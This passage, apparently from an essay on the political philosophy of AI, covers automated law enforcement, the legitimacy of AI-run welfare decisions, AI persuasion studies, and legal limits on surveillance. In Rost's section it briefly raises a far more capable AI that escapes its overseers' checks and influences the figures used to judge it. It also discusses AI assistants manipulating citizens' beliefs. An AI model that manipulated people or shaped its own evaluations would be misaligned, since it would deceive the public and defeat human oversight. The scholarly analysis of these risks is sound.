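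### The costs of imperfect enforcement

Imperfect enforcement also lets the police choose whom to punish. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who argues that stereotypes are especially dangerous when police officers act on them. US officers often use a minor traffic offence as an excuse to look for evidence of something else. When they do this repeatedly to people from one ethnic group, they alienate the whole community. If a camera tickets every speeding driver, officers can't choose which of them to punish for speeding.

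Victims have an even stronger claim. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016) tells a story about the Watcher, a machine that reports almost every crime and who committed it. It identifies murderers and rapists, clears the wrongly accused, and reports police officers who use excessive force. Some characters suggest limiting it to one crime in three, so that people keep some freedom to break bad laws. The narrator asks how anyone could explain that lottery to victims. The question is a good one, because a society can find out which of its laws are unjust without letting murders go undetected.

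A commentator argued that automated surveillance deters crime. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) replied by asking whether he would want a high-resolution police camera pointed at his own front door. This is a fair point about privacy, but someone who had been burgled several times might accept the camera.

Certain detection could also allow milder penalties. The average cost of an offence to an offender is

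p × F

where p is the chance of being caught and F is the fine. If a speeding driver has a 1% chance of a $200 fine, each offence costs $2 on average. With certain detection, a $2 fine would have the same average cost, and a few unlucky drivers would no longer pay for everyone else. Re cites the legal scholar Paul Rosenzweig, who expected better detection to require either lighter punishments in general or a narrower definition of wrongdoing.

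Lighter fines would partly answer Hartzog and colleagues' complaint about harshness. But even at $2 each, 500 tickets from one commute would cost $1,000, so legislators would also have to decide what counts as a single offence. A small fine also wouldn't help someone who would lose their job once their conviction became public.

### Would legislatures repeal bad laws?

If a bad law were fully enforced against everyone, voters might demand its repeal. Bullock and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of automated enforcement, but they also fear that such enforcement could entrench existing laws. Re uses a story to test the more hopeful possibility.

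The narrator, who helped design the Watcher, looks back from 2031. He had expected it to undermine the drug laws by exposing the children of prosecutors and chief executives as well as people with less influence. On its first day, it reports far more offenders than the police can arrest. It soon publishes their names, and the stigma makes it hard for them to campaign against the laws they broke. Many rich and well-connected offenders ask prosecutors for mercy instead of seeking repeal. Employers and parents like knowing who uses drugs. As fear of the Watcher reduces drug use, the police can punish a larger share of the remaining offenders, and the campaign for reform fades. Most of the old laws survive, with penalties about as harsh as before.

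Because violations are now easy to detect, legislators are then tempted to regulate more of life. Some even propose making it an offence not to brush one's teeth twice a day. The Supreme Court eventually stops the government from using the Watcher to enforce laws that do not serve a substantial public interest, and juries begin to acquit guilty people out of mercy. Re's story is fiction, so it can show how repeal might fail but not how likely that is. It also suggests that judges and juries could provide some of the leniency that the police no longer would.

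Voters sometimes react when enforcement affects them. Hartzog and colleagues report that 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red-light cameras in 2015. But they were rejecting the cameras, not the law against running red lights. Repeal seems most likely when an offence is common and carries little shame, because many voters are then willing to defend it. The sodomy laws would have been much harder to repeal this way, because most voters would not have expected prosecution and those who did would have risked disgrace by speaking out.

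### Seeing everything and punishing some of it

Tokson warns that AI surveillance can enable selective enforcement, in which officials punish some offenders and ignore others who have done the same thing. Officials have the widest choice of targets when they detect every offence but punish only some. In Re's story, police and prosecutors cannot act on all of the Watcher's early reports, which gives them "more discretion than ever".

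Suppose, using invented figures, that each of a city's 100,000 adults commits one minor offence a month, and that the police can punish 1,000 people. The mayor has 500 active critics. If the police detect 2% of offences, they will have evidence against about ten of the critics. If they detect every offence, they will have evidence against all 500 and could punish them all using only half their capacity.

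Every charge would be true, so a critic who was charged could not prove their innocence. They would have to show that the police had ignored other people who did the same thing, and the police would hold most of the evidence. Publishing anonymous figures on detected and punished offences could help outsiders notice bias without shaming people, which the Watcher does by publishing their names.

Perfect detection reduces police favouritism only if punishment is equally consistent. Hartzog and colleagues' remedy, in which an officer reviews every case, has the same difficulty, because the officer can show mercy to a frightened parent but can also do a favour for a friend.

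### Which kind of enforcement is worse?

The arguments apply differently to detection and design.

| Argument | Enforcement by detection | Enforcement by design |
|---|---|---|
| **Legislators expected leniency** | Applies unless officials can waive penalties or lawmakers reduce them | Applies unless people can override the device in an emergency |
| **Disobedience reveals bad laws** | Applies when fear of punishment stops people from disobeying | Applies more strongly, because nobody can disobey |
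| **Civil disobedience brings reform** | Applies partly, because people can still protest openly but may be unable to plan in secret | Applies to any law that a device can enforce |
| **People lose practice in judgement** | Applies mainly if a machine also tells people what to do | Applies if devices control much of daily life |
| **Officials choose whom to punish** | Applies strongly if they punish only some offenders | Applies only if they can choose whom the device restricts |

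Enforcement by design is the greater threat to political change because it can make disobedience impossible. Custers adds that people often cannot tell who set the rule in a device or how to challenge it. Still, enforcement by design is easy to defend for a few clear physical dangers. Designing drones to stay away from runways prevents deaths and takes away little that a free society needs, especially if rescuers can get permission to fly there.

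Detection is easiest to defend for violent crimes, where victims have the most to gain. But it might be hard to limit it to those crimes. In Re's story, the Watcher at first reports only certain violent felonies and threats to national security. A week later, after a financial fraud, the public extends it to all serious felonies. People accused of minor offences then ask it to prove their innocence, and it eventually covers almost every crime. Each extension is difficult to refuse because it helps people with a reasonable claim.

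## When is power exercised through AI legitimate?

Governments can use AI to help people as well as to punish them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's welfare office receives a million disability claims a year. Its officials get 10 in every 100 wrong, by refusing people who qualify or paying people who do not. An AI system that reads the same medical and employment records gets 3 in 100 wrong, so the government has it decide the claims instead. Each year 70,000 more people get the right decision. Is the government's power over claimants legitimate?

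Stone and Mittelstadt explain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that greater accuracy is not enough to make power legitimate, because someone can use a power well without having a right to it. A neighbour who is good at assessing disability claims could not simply start ruling on them. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an office with a lawful power to decide claims may not need new permission to use software. But automation often gives power to someone new. If engineers at a private company choose how much weight to give a doctor's letter relative to a patchy work history, they are making welfare policy, perhaps without the agreement of any voter or minister.

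### What the main accounts imply

Raz's service conception, which tests an authority by whether people do better following it than using their own judgement, seems to favour the system. An official who wants to pay everyone who qualifies, and nobody else, will succeed more often by following the system. Second-guessing it would bring errors back. If officials substituted their own judgement in a random fifth of cases, the error rate would rise from 3% to

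0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%

Raz also holds that for some choices, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, but a benefit decision is hardly one of them.

However, the test suits the official better than the claimant, because a refusal leaves claimants without money rather than telling them how to act. Claimants can believe that the system is usually right without having given anyone power over their income. Even the official may have reason to keep some independence. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that if good results justify obedience, they support a habit of obeying that people can break, rather than complete deference. An official with this habit would normally follow the system but step in if it had confused two people with the same name.

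The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture what makes democratic government legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* reports his objection that the test cannot rule out the legitimacy of a rational and expert dictator. Likewise, if accuracy were all that mattered, the welfare system would have the same right to decide claims whether a parliament had adopted it or a general had installed it after a coup.

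Consent does little to make the system legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often fail this standard because people can neither understand them nor refuse to deal with them. Someone who is too ill to work and needs the money has about as much choice as Hume's poor peasant. Wellman's samaritan account could justify taxing people to support that person, but it does not establish who should decide the claim.

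Rawls's standard concerns the reasons behind the rules. Suppose the system has learned that people who apply late at night tend to recover sooner, and counts this against them. The pattern may be real, but few people would accept it as a reason to refuse support. Stone and Mittelstadt think public reason has a role but will leave many such questions open. This seems right, because citizens could agree on every constitutional principle and still disagree about how to assess back pain.

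Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. On Christiano's account, if a legislature elected by equals adopted the system, even people who had opposed it would have a duty to accept its decisions, provided they could see that it treated them as equals. David Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out a related view, that a state may enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. On views like these, two welfare offices could make identical decisions and only one of them be legitimate.

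### What the power is for, how it works and who holds it

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar tries to explain why people should object even to AI that governs well. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Such power conflicts with three democratic values. A welfare office, for example, could wrongly interfere in claimants' lives, which threatens their liberty even if it never interferes. It also stands above the claimants, which threatens their equality. And if citizens have no influence over the office, they are not governing themselves.

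A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections, as it might in an emergency, but it doesn't remove them. Lazar argues that a government should remove them if it reasonably can. It therefore has to justify what it uses power for, how it uses that power and who uses it. He calls meeting the "how" requirement procedural legitimacy and meeting the "who" requirement proper authority. Most philosophers would treat both as parts of normative legitimacy.

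Paying the right people is a good answer to the first question. To answer the second, the office would need to keep to a defined task, apply published rules consistently, show claimants the evidence against them and let them appeal. The third question concerns the people behind the system. Lazar's example is Northpointe, a US company whose COMPAS software predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Previously, people could influence bail decisions in many parts of the country at once only through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do it by telling engineers to change the software's definition of fairness.

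Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of proper authority. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar considers the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts. He finds many of its rulings reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook created the board itself, so the people whose speech it governs never authorised it.

Lazar holds that the right to govern must come from the governed community through democratic procedures. He bases this on equality and self-government, but his argument will not persuade someone who values these only for their results. The disagreement between Raz and Christiano therefore remains unresolved in the third question.

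### Why citizens are owed explanations

Citizens cannot authorise or challenge a power they cannot examine. Lazar derives a publicity requirement from this: a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the right people are governing in the right way. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger claiming to be a constable orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot check the claim, so Lazar concludes that the order gives you no reason to obey, even though the town did choose this person.

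He compares authorisation to consent. People who do not know what they are agreeing to have hardly consented, and they cannot sensibly withdraw their consent if they never learn how someone is using it. Similarly, voters who do not know what rules the welfare system applies have hardly authorised it, and cannot tell when they should stop supporting it.

On this argument, the government owes explanations mainly to the whole political community. Suppose the system refuses a claimant who does not qualify, but uses a rule that no legislature approved. The claimant may have no complaint about the result, but other citizens do, because someone else made a decision that belonged to them. The office does not have to explain every calculation or each of its million decisions, but it must be able to explain its system, and particular decisions when the stakes are high enough. It would have to show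 which rules and data the system uses, whether trivial changes to a file would alter the result, and who is responsible. Auditors can test for discrimination by changing only a claimant's recorded race, though other details, such as an address, may reveal race indirectly.

An explanation can reveal that a system is applying a rule it should not apply, as Lazar notes of Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme averaged people's income to calculate whether they had received too much in benefits, then automatically demanded repayment. If someone earned $26,000 in six months and then lost their job, averaging made it look as though they had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that this averaging gave it no legal basis for a debt.

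Lazar argues that medicine can put accuracy ahead of explanation because it has safeguards that government often lacks. A patient would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand, and many people think accuracy matters more than explanation whenever the stakes are high. Researchers can test a drug in controlled trials, though, and patients usually have good reason to trust that their doctors want them to recover. Governments cannot run such a trial on a judge's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

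Disability claims are easier to check because specialists can reassess a sample of them. But someone still has to decide how ill a person must be to count as unable to work. If ministers quietly made that standard stricter, the system could apply it with even fewer errors while refusing thousands more people. Those extra refusals would come from the new standard rather than from mistakes in applying it, which would be a reason to ask ministers to explain the change.

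### Governing without giving orders

Political philosophers have mostly asked what gives a state the right to make laws and punish people who break them. Lazar argues that AI can also govern by determining in advance what people can do. For example, a welfare office might offer an online assistant that never mentions one of the benefits, or a form that does not let people submit claims the system predicts will fail. Claimants then receive no order to go away and no refusal they could appeal. Designers can also create new options, or steer each person by continually adjusting what that person sees.

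Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city in which people spend most of their lives. Its software makes it impossible to hit someone, steal their virtual property or send a forbidden message. The city has no laws, so nobody has a duty to obey them, but one could still reasonably ask what gave its designers the right to make these choices. Lazar concludes that the right to rule cannot simply be a right to be obeyed. He proposes a broader right to govern, which corresponds to a duty not to resist.

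Walls and locks also remove options, but they are expensive to move, whereas software can cheaply treat each person differently. Lazar thinks law has two useful features that government by design lacks: people have to know a law to follow it, and they can choose to break it. A designer can enforce a restriction without disclosing it.

Language models add another difficulty, because their developers train them on broad and sometimes conflicting principles. The model must weigh those principles in each conversation, so Lazar regards the model itself as exercising power, though he does not mean that it is morally responsible. Societies also give discretion to judges and officials, but they can choose those people and hold them to account for abusing it.

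In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen objects that Lazar begins with those who hold power and asks what entitles them to it. She would begin with the people they govern and ask what options those people need to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Iris Marion Young have long taken this approach, and could therefore see injustice in families, markets and customs that no ruler had designed.

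For a disabled person, the obstacle may be a claim form, a missing bus route and an employer who will not write a letter. No single person has wronged them, so asking whether they have a real opportunity to claim identifies the problem more directly than asking who had the right to create the obstacle, which may not reveal it at all.

Jorgensen also denies that law differs from AI as sharply as Lazar suggests. Well into the 1880s, US law prevented married women from keeping property in their own names by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person, so it did not need to forbid them. Some options, such as being a legal parent or standing for office, exist only if an institution provides for them, and a government can remove these without anyone's cooperation. General abilities, such as speaking, are much harder to control, whether by law or by software. While Chinese protesters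 held up blank paper in 2022, supporters online got past the censors with long posts that repeated the words for "good" and "yes".

Qualifying for a disability benefit is an option of the first kind, so the welfare office could remove that option even before it had any AI. Jorgensen's objection improves Lazar's theory more than it refutes it. Her approach is better at finding people whom a system has left out, and his helps identify who must fix the problem. Jorgensen accepts that AI brings some new dangers, including fewer officials who might refuse to enforce a bad rule. She also wants people to have a right to help shape the systems they live under, not just to use them.

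### Rules that people recognise as theirs

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes that governments let citizens help make the rules through institutions people already regard as speaking for them. He is writing about perceived legitimacy, and thinks even a safe and benevolent AI could face a crisis if people do not accept its right to govern. Social media let far more people publish their views, but it also led them to question why a few companies should control public debate.

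Abiri gives three reasons to doubt that power exercised through AI is legitimate. People cannot see the reasons for an AI system's decisions, private companies write rules that affect the public, and government agencies automate their work in ways that weaken hearings, written reasons and appeals. He suggests that a legislature or regulator publicly adopt the principles a model must follow. For the welfare office, this could mean a plain-language rulebook, a record of every change to the system and an impartial review of disputed claims. Engineers would translate the rulebook into instructions for the model, and auditors would check the result.

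The appearance of law can also win acceptance that a government does not deserve. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legality made Chinese respondents see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as letting people speak and treating them with respect, had a larger effect. Abiri warns against consultations that are only ceremonies, but a convincing ceremony would pass a test of legitimacy based on recognition.

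### An authority that people cannot follow

Publishing the rules helps only if people can understand how an authority applies them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled can think in roughly the same ways. He considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution and is assumed to be trying to do its job. The AI has a limited task and must seek renewal, and human officials have the authority to dismiss it.

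Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might fail to understand such an AI. Its reasoning may be opaque because they lack access or suitable tools, as with COMPAS, a simple statistical model that its maker kept secret. Or its reasoning may be incomprehensible, so that nobody could follow it even with full access. Better research tools might solve the first problem but not the second. If the reasoning were incomprehensible, Rost argues, citizens could not judge whether the AI's reasons were acceptable, as Rawls requires.

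An AI with authority would also be harder to hold to account. Overseers of a central bank can usually make up for a weakness in one check with another. If the bank is secretive about its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace them. But seeing what an authority does, making it explain itself and punishing its failures all require overseers who can judge its performance. Rost expects all three checks to weaken together if an AI is far more capable than its overseers.

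The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone, however kind, has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. Rost thinks a permanent gap in ability would create this kind of domination, and that no known institution could remove it. He considers two other problems more manageable: keeping the AI within its limited task, and making sure society could cope if it failed.

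Rost infers too quickly that people cannot check a decision if they cannot follow the reasoning behind it. A mathematician may find a theorem through an intuition that nobody else understands and then write a proof that others can verify. The welfare system might compare millions of records in ways no human could, then identify three documents that show why a person qualifies. Checking would be harder for a decision about interest rates or war, which may rest on forecasts that nobody can test in advance. Rost also considers only a single AI, though he acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better.

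Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, hold that a human must remain answerable for some decisions however capable AI becomes, because governing includes being accountable for what one does. They do not claim that the human will decide better. Putting a person in the process is not enough to achieve this accountability. An official who approved 400 of an AI system's decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and would mostly be accepting blame for decisions the system had made.

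### Human officials are opaque too

Officials do not always know why they decide as they do. An official may refuse a claim because she is tired or dislikes the claimant's accent, then give a respectable reason that she sincerely believes. If legitimate power required access to the real causes of every decision, most human governments would be illegitimate too.

Lazar replies that institutions need to show only which rules an official applied, what evidence was in the file and whether similar claimants got the same answer, not what the official was thinking. He thinks AI systems could meet this standard too. In some ways they are easier to examine than officials, because auditors can run one claim through a system a thousand times with different names and addresses. They could not do this with an official, who would remember the file.

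But an AI's explanation of its own decision may be no more reliable than the tired official's, so auditors would need such tests as well. A prejudiced official harms the people in one caseload, and a colleague may notice, but the same prejudice hidden in the welfare system could affect all million claims. AI could therefore need more frequent inspection than officials, even if it meets the same standard of explanation.

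### Do people accept decisions by AI?

In one of several experiments on attitudes to AI in government, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in 2020 about European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results as highly when politicians and AI decided together as when politicians decided alone, but thought citizens had more say under the existing system, in which politicians decide alone.

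Explanations can help too. In experiments published in 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud to participants. Explaining the decision raised participants' trust more than giving outsiders access to the algorithm did. The effects differed between the two cases, so a welfare office could not assume that explanations would always increase trust.

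In a 2022 study of public decisions, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin found that people saw an algorithm as more legitimate if a human oversaw it, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. An office could therefore gain support by hiring officials to approve decisions they had no time to examine.

Average opinion can also hide the views of the people most affected. For a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide welfare claims. Most were willing to accept slightly less accurate decisions if claimants got them faster. People who claimed benefits were less willing to accept AI. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when paid for accurate guesses. A majority could therefore approve a system that mainly governs a minority while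 misjudging that minority's views.

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy in imagined cases. People may react differently when a real system stops their payments, or may stop questioning it once they get used to it. Stone and Mittelstadt expect people to stop questioning it, because they tend not to re-examine institutions they rely on every day. They add that automated decisions can seem more objective than they are, and that companies often keep the details secret. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light.

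### When power produces its own support

Surveys of whether people think a government has a right to rule are more informative when the government has not shaped the answers. Suppose the welfare office's AI assistant talks to every claimant, remembers what reassures them and becomes better at defending the government. After five years, 90% of people say the government has a right to rule, and they sincerely believe it rather than saying it out of fear.

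The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought such belief might count for nothing. In an essay published in 2005, after his death, he argued that a state has to offer a justification to the people it coerces, because merely overpowering them is not a way of governing them. Under what he called the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. A government that used this power to obtain the 90% therefore cannot cite the figure as evidence of its right to rule.

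Influence alone does not make agreement worthless. Every state teaches children about its institutions, and many citizens of decent democracies first learned to support theirs at school. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Someone who learns that a teacher recommended democracy can go on believing in it for the reasons the teacher gave, but discovering that an AI assistant hid every report of wrongful refusals gives a person reason to think again.

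Williams's principle is about coercive power, and a conversation is not coercion. A citizen who can ignore the assistant, read a hostile newspaper and ask a rival AI has not been forced to believe anything. The principle applies more clearly if people must use the assistant to get their benefits, or if the government punishes its critics and bans competing systems. The government could strengthen this control by using surveillance to learn which arguments persuade which people and where doubts are spreading.

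Even asking how people got their beliefs can fail to expose indoctrination, because a thoroughly indoctrinated person might learn exactly how the government trained them and be grateful. It therefore also matters whether people could hear critics while they were forming their views. A government whose support fails the test may still be legitimate, but its defenders need another argument for its legitimacy.

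### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiment on political persuasion by AI appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those a model had tried to persuade with a control group. When they combined the methods that worked best, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

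Training a model to persuade and telling it to use plenty of information increased its persuasiveness the most. Adapting the argument to personal details added less than one point on average. This is some comfort to people who fear that a government could use their private data to control their opinions, though the experiment did not test years of surveillance. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. A month after people talked with one of the models, more than a third of the original effect remained.

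Changing votes seems harder, at least in the United States. Also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved around 10 points. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

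Participants in such studies have agreed to talk to an AI about politics, which many people would not do in ordinary life, and they hear little from the other side during the conversation. But a government would not need to persuade everyone. If its assistant changed the votes of 2% of a country's 40 million voters, it would change 800,000 votes, and no one could say which voters it had influenced. *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar, 2022) describes work by Claire Benn and Lazar on this kind of influence, which can manipulate a population even though few individuals are likely to be manipulated.

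Persuasion can also happen without an argument. In an experiment that Lazar cites, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Its suggestions affected what they wrote and the opinions they later reported, and most did not notice its bias. A welfare office that helped people write comments on government policy could influence those comments in the same way.

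### Informing citizens or manufacturing their consent

A government should be able to correct false beliefs about itself. Thomas Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI can help correct false beliefs. They had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that responded to the evidence each of them gave for it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims true and none false.

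Truth is necessary for informing people but not sufficient. The welfare assistant could tell claimants that errors had fallen from 10% to 3% and never mention that the remaining errors mostly affected people with mental illnesses. This would be true but leave a false impression. Christiano, as Zimmermann and colleagues summarise him, adds that some people get less reliable information from those around them and are easier to manipulate. A government that found and targeted them would give citizens unequal influence even if it never lied.

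Governments could make their persuasion easier to judge by publishing what their AI assistants are allowed to say about the government, and by letting outsiders test whether different people get different accounts. Critics need a comparable chance to reach the same audience. A welfare office is informing people if it explains a new rule to everyone in the same words and links to the opposition's reply, but it is manufacturing consent if it uses their medical records to work out what will stop them from complaining. Many cases will fall in between, such as an assistant that truthfully reassures anxious people just before an election. It seems safest for a government not to use essential services to defend its record.

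### Can good results be enough?

A government whose people are healthy, safe and well off may claim that these results give it a right to rule, which is a stronger claim than that they make it popular. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think that what matters about political power is how well people use it, and the welfare example shows why this view is attractive. Going back to human officials would mean 70,000 more wrong decisions a year. Some of the people affected would lose their homes, and the proper authority of the official who refused them would be little consolation.

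David Estlund objects that knowing better than other people does not make someone their boss. Lazar likewise thinks that people have reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator simply because he is a dictator. Someone who cares only about results will deny this, but they still need to know what the results are. Rost points out that an independent check on a far more capable AI might be impossible. People would need measures of success, and the AI might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. The AI could also influence the figures people used to judge it.

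The welfare office does not face that problem yet, since doctors can still reassess a sample of its cases, but its results could get worse later. If a government's right to rule depends on good results, it loses that right when the results get worse, but people may have no power to remove it. Elections, courts and appeals are partly ways of making good results last. A defender of rule by results could therefore accept all of these safeguards while holding that they are valuable only as a means to good results.

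Simmons distinguishes between a justified state and a legitimate one. Similarly, the system's accuracy can justify using it in the meantime, and may even make it wrong to switch it off, without giving whoever installed it a right to decide. The legislature could then make its use legitimate by approving the rules, opening the system to auditors and creating an independent appeal. These changes need not make the decisions less accurate, and appeals would probably correct some of the remaining 30,000 errors.

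The accounts conflict in practice only if these safeguards have serious drawbacks. Suppose a version of the system simple enough for citizens to examine got 4% of claims wrong instead of 3%, making 10,000 more mistakes a year. Arneson would ask how the extra openness helped the people affected by those mistakes. Christiano could answer that it let everyone see that they were being treated as equals, and that claimants should have a say in whether this justified the additional mistakes.

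## Who limits AI surveillance in democracies, and do the limits hold?

A welfare office can publish its rules and let claimants appeal, but surveillance often works only if the people being watched do not know about it, so they cannot challenge it. Democracies therefore rely on others to limit it: legislatures, courts, official overseers of intelligence agencies and, more recently, the companies that sell AI.

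### Laws with gaps

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Since February 2025 it has barred police from doing this live in public places, except to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, or suspects in certain serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must then approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

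Police who search recorded footage face looser rules, even though a protester they identify the next morning is hardly better off than one they identify during the march. Under the Act, these rules were set to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Hungary soon tested the EU's ban on live facial recognition by police. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed events such as Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was only a minor offence. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the police compared images quickly enough for the identification to count as live. That June a huge crowd marched anyway. Its size seems to have protected the participants sooner than EU law did, and the police later said they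 would not penalise them.

The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates it. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a government that called a protest movement a security threat could try to exempt its surveillance of that movement from the Act. Other laws would still apply. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applies when governments make phone companies hand over data, even for national security.

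The United States has no comparable federal law. Its main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. But federal agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, who collect them from phone apps, and government lawyers have argued that a purchase is not a search. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

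The gap mattered less when agencies could not analyse most of what they collected. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass data collection, the agency struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example was a case involving one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that language models can now do the analysis. For example, someone who once logged in to a delivery service with an anonymous social media account may have linked that account to their home address, and an agency could buy the data that reveals the link.

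Ball concludes that only policy and budgets now prevent pervasive surveillance. That is an overstatement when it comes to predicting who will become an opponent, because false alarms remain a serious problem. The claim is more convincing for identifying people who have already spoken out, which is enough to frighten many of them.

### Courts that arrive late

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the underground a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration using a "quickly assembled" object.

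Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. He could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges inferred that they had, because the police had found him so quickly and the government did not deny using it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), they held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. They added that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that using it against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by law.

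The inference about evidence may be as important as the principle, because a government could otherwise defeat any complaint by keeping no records. But the judgment came almost four years after the arrest, and by then Russia had left the Convention and passed a law against carrying out such judgments. The ruling is more useful in the 46 countries that still belong to the court's system, where national judges can apply it.

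When a court rules against a surveillance program, the government may be able to comply by changing only its procedures. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The ruling narrowed that discretion, which is a real gain, but the force rewrote its policy and later resumed using the technology, including in Cardiff.

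American courts usually ask whether surveillance invaded someone's reasonable expectation of privacy. That test works better for a hidden microphone than for a network of street cameras, each of which records only what any passer-by could see. Tokson proposes that judges also read the Fourth Amendment as a protection against a drift toward authoritarianism. They would assume that the police will use an AI system widely and aggressively, and would set limits before the system gives anyone a monopoly of force.

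In exchange, Tokson would require less than the individual warrant that courts often demand in privacy cases. Police could search video after someone reported a crime, but only for places or people clearly connected with it. Courts or legislatures might also limit these searches to serious crimes and bar the AI from reporting crimes on its own. The ban on AI reports would matter a great deal under current US law, because officers who arrest someone for even a trivial offence can search the person and sometimes the car.

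Tokson bases his rules for police robots on the reasons courts give human officers so much latitude. An officer may shoot in self-defence or pat down a suspect for weapons because the officer could die, but a robot is property. Tokson would therefore never let a robot use deadly force to defend itself, and would normally require a human operator to direct any deadly force used to protect others. He would also give civilian boards power over which crimes AI systems may police.

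Judges could object that this proposal asks them to forecast political decline, which they are not trained to do, and to restrict systems that nobody has yet abused. Tokson replies that a court that waits for abuse may act too late. Another difficulty is that American courts mostly enforce the Fourth Amendment by excluding evidence from trials, which does little for a person whom the police watch and intimidate but never charge.

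### Overseers of secret agencies

Glukhin knew that the police had found him, but people watched by an intelligence agency rarely find out, so someone with access to secret files has to check on their behalf. In Britain, ministers and independent judicial commissioners must both approve the most intrusive warrants, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff inspect the agencies.

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, concludes that UK intelligence agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map people's relationships, track and predict their movements, and pick intelligence targets. The group had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It found that when the government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules, so they use AI with "few guardrails or consequences".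 In its 2025 *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the group had already complained that the government had missed chances for nearly a decade to give its AI tools a legal basis.

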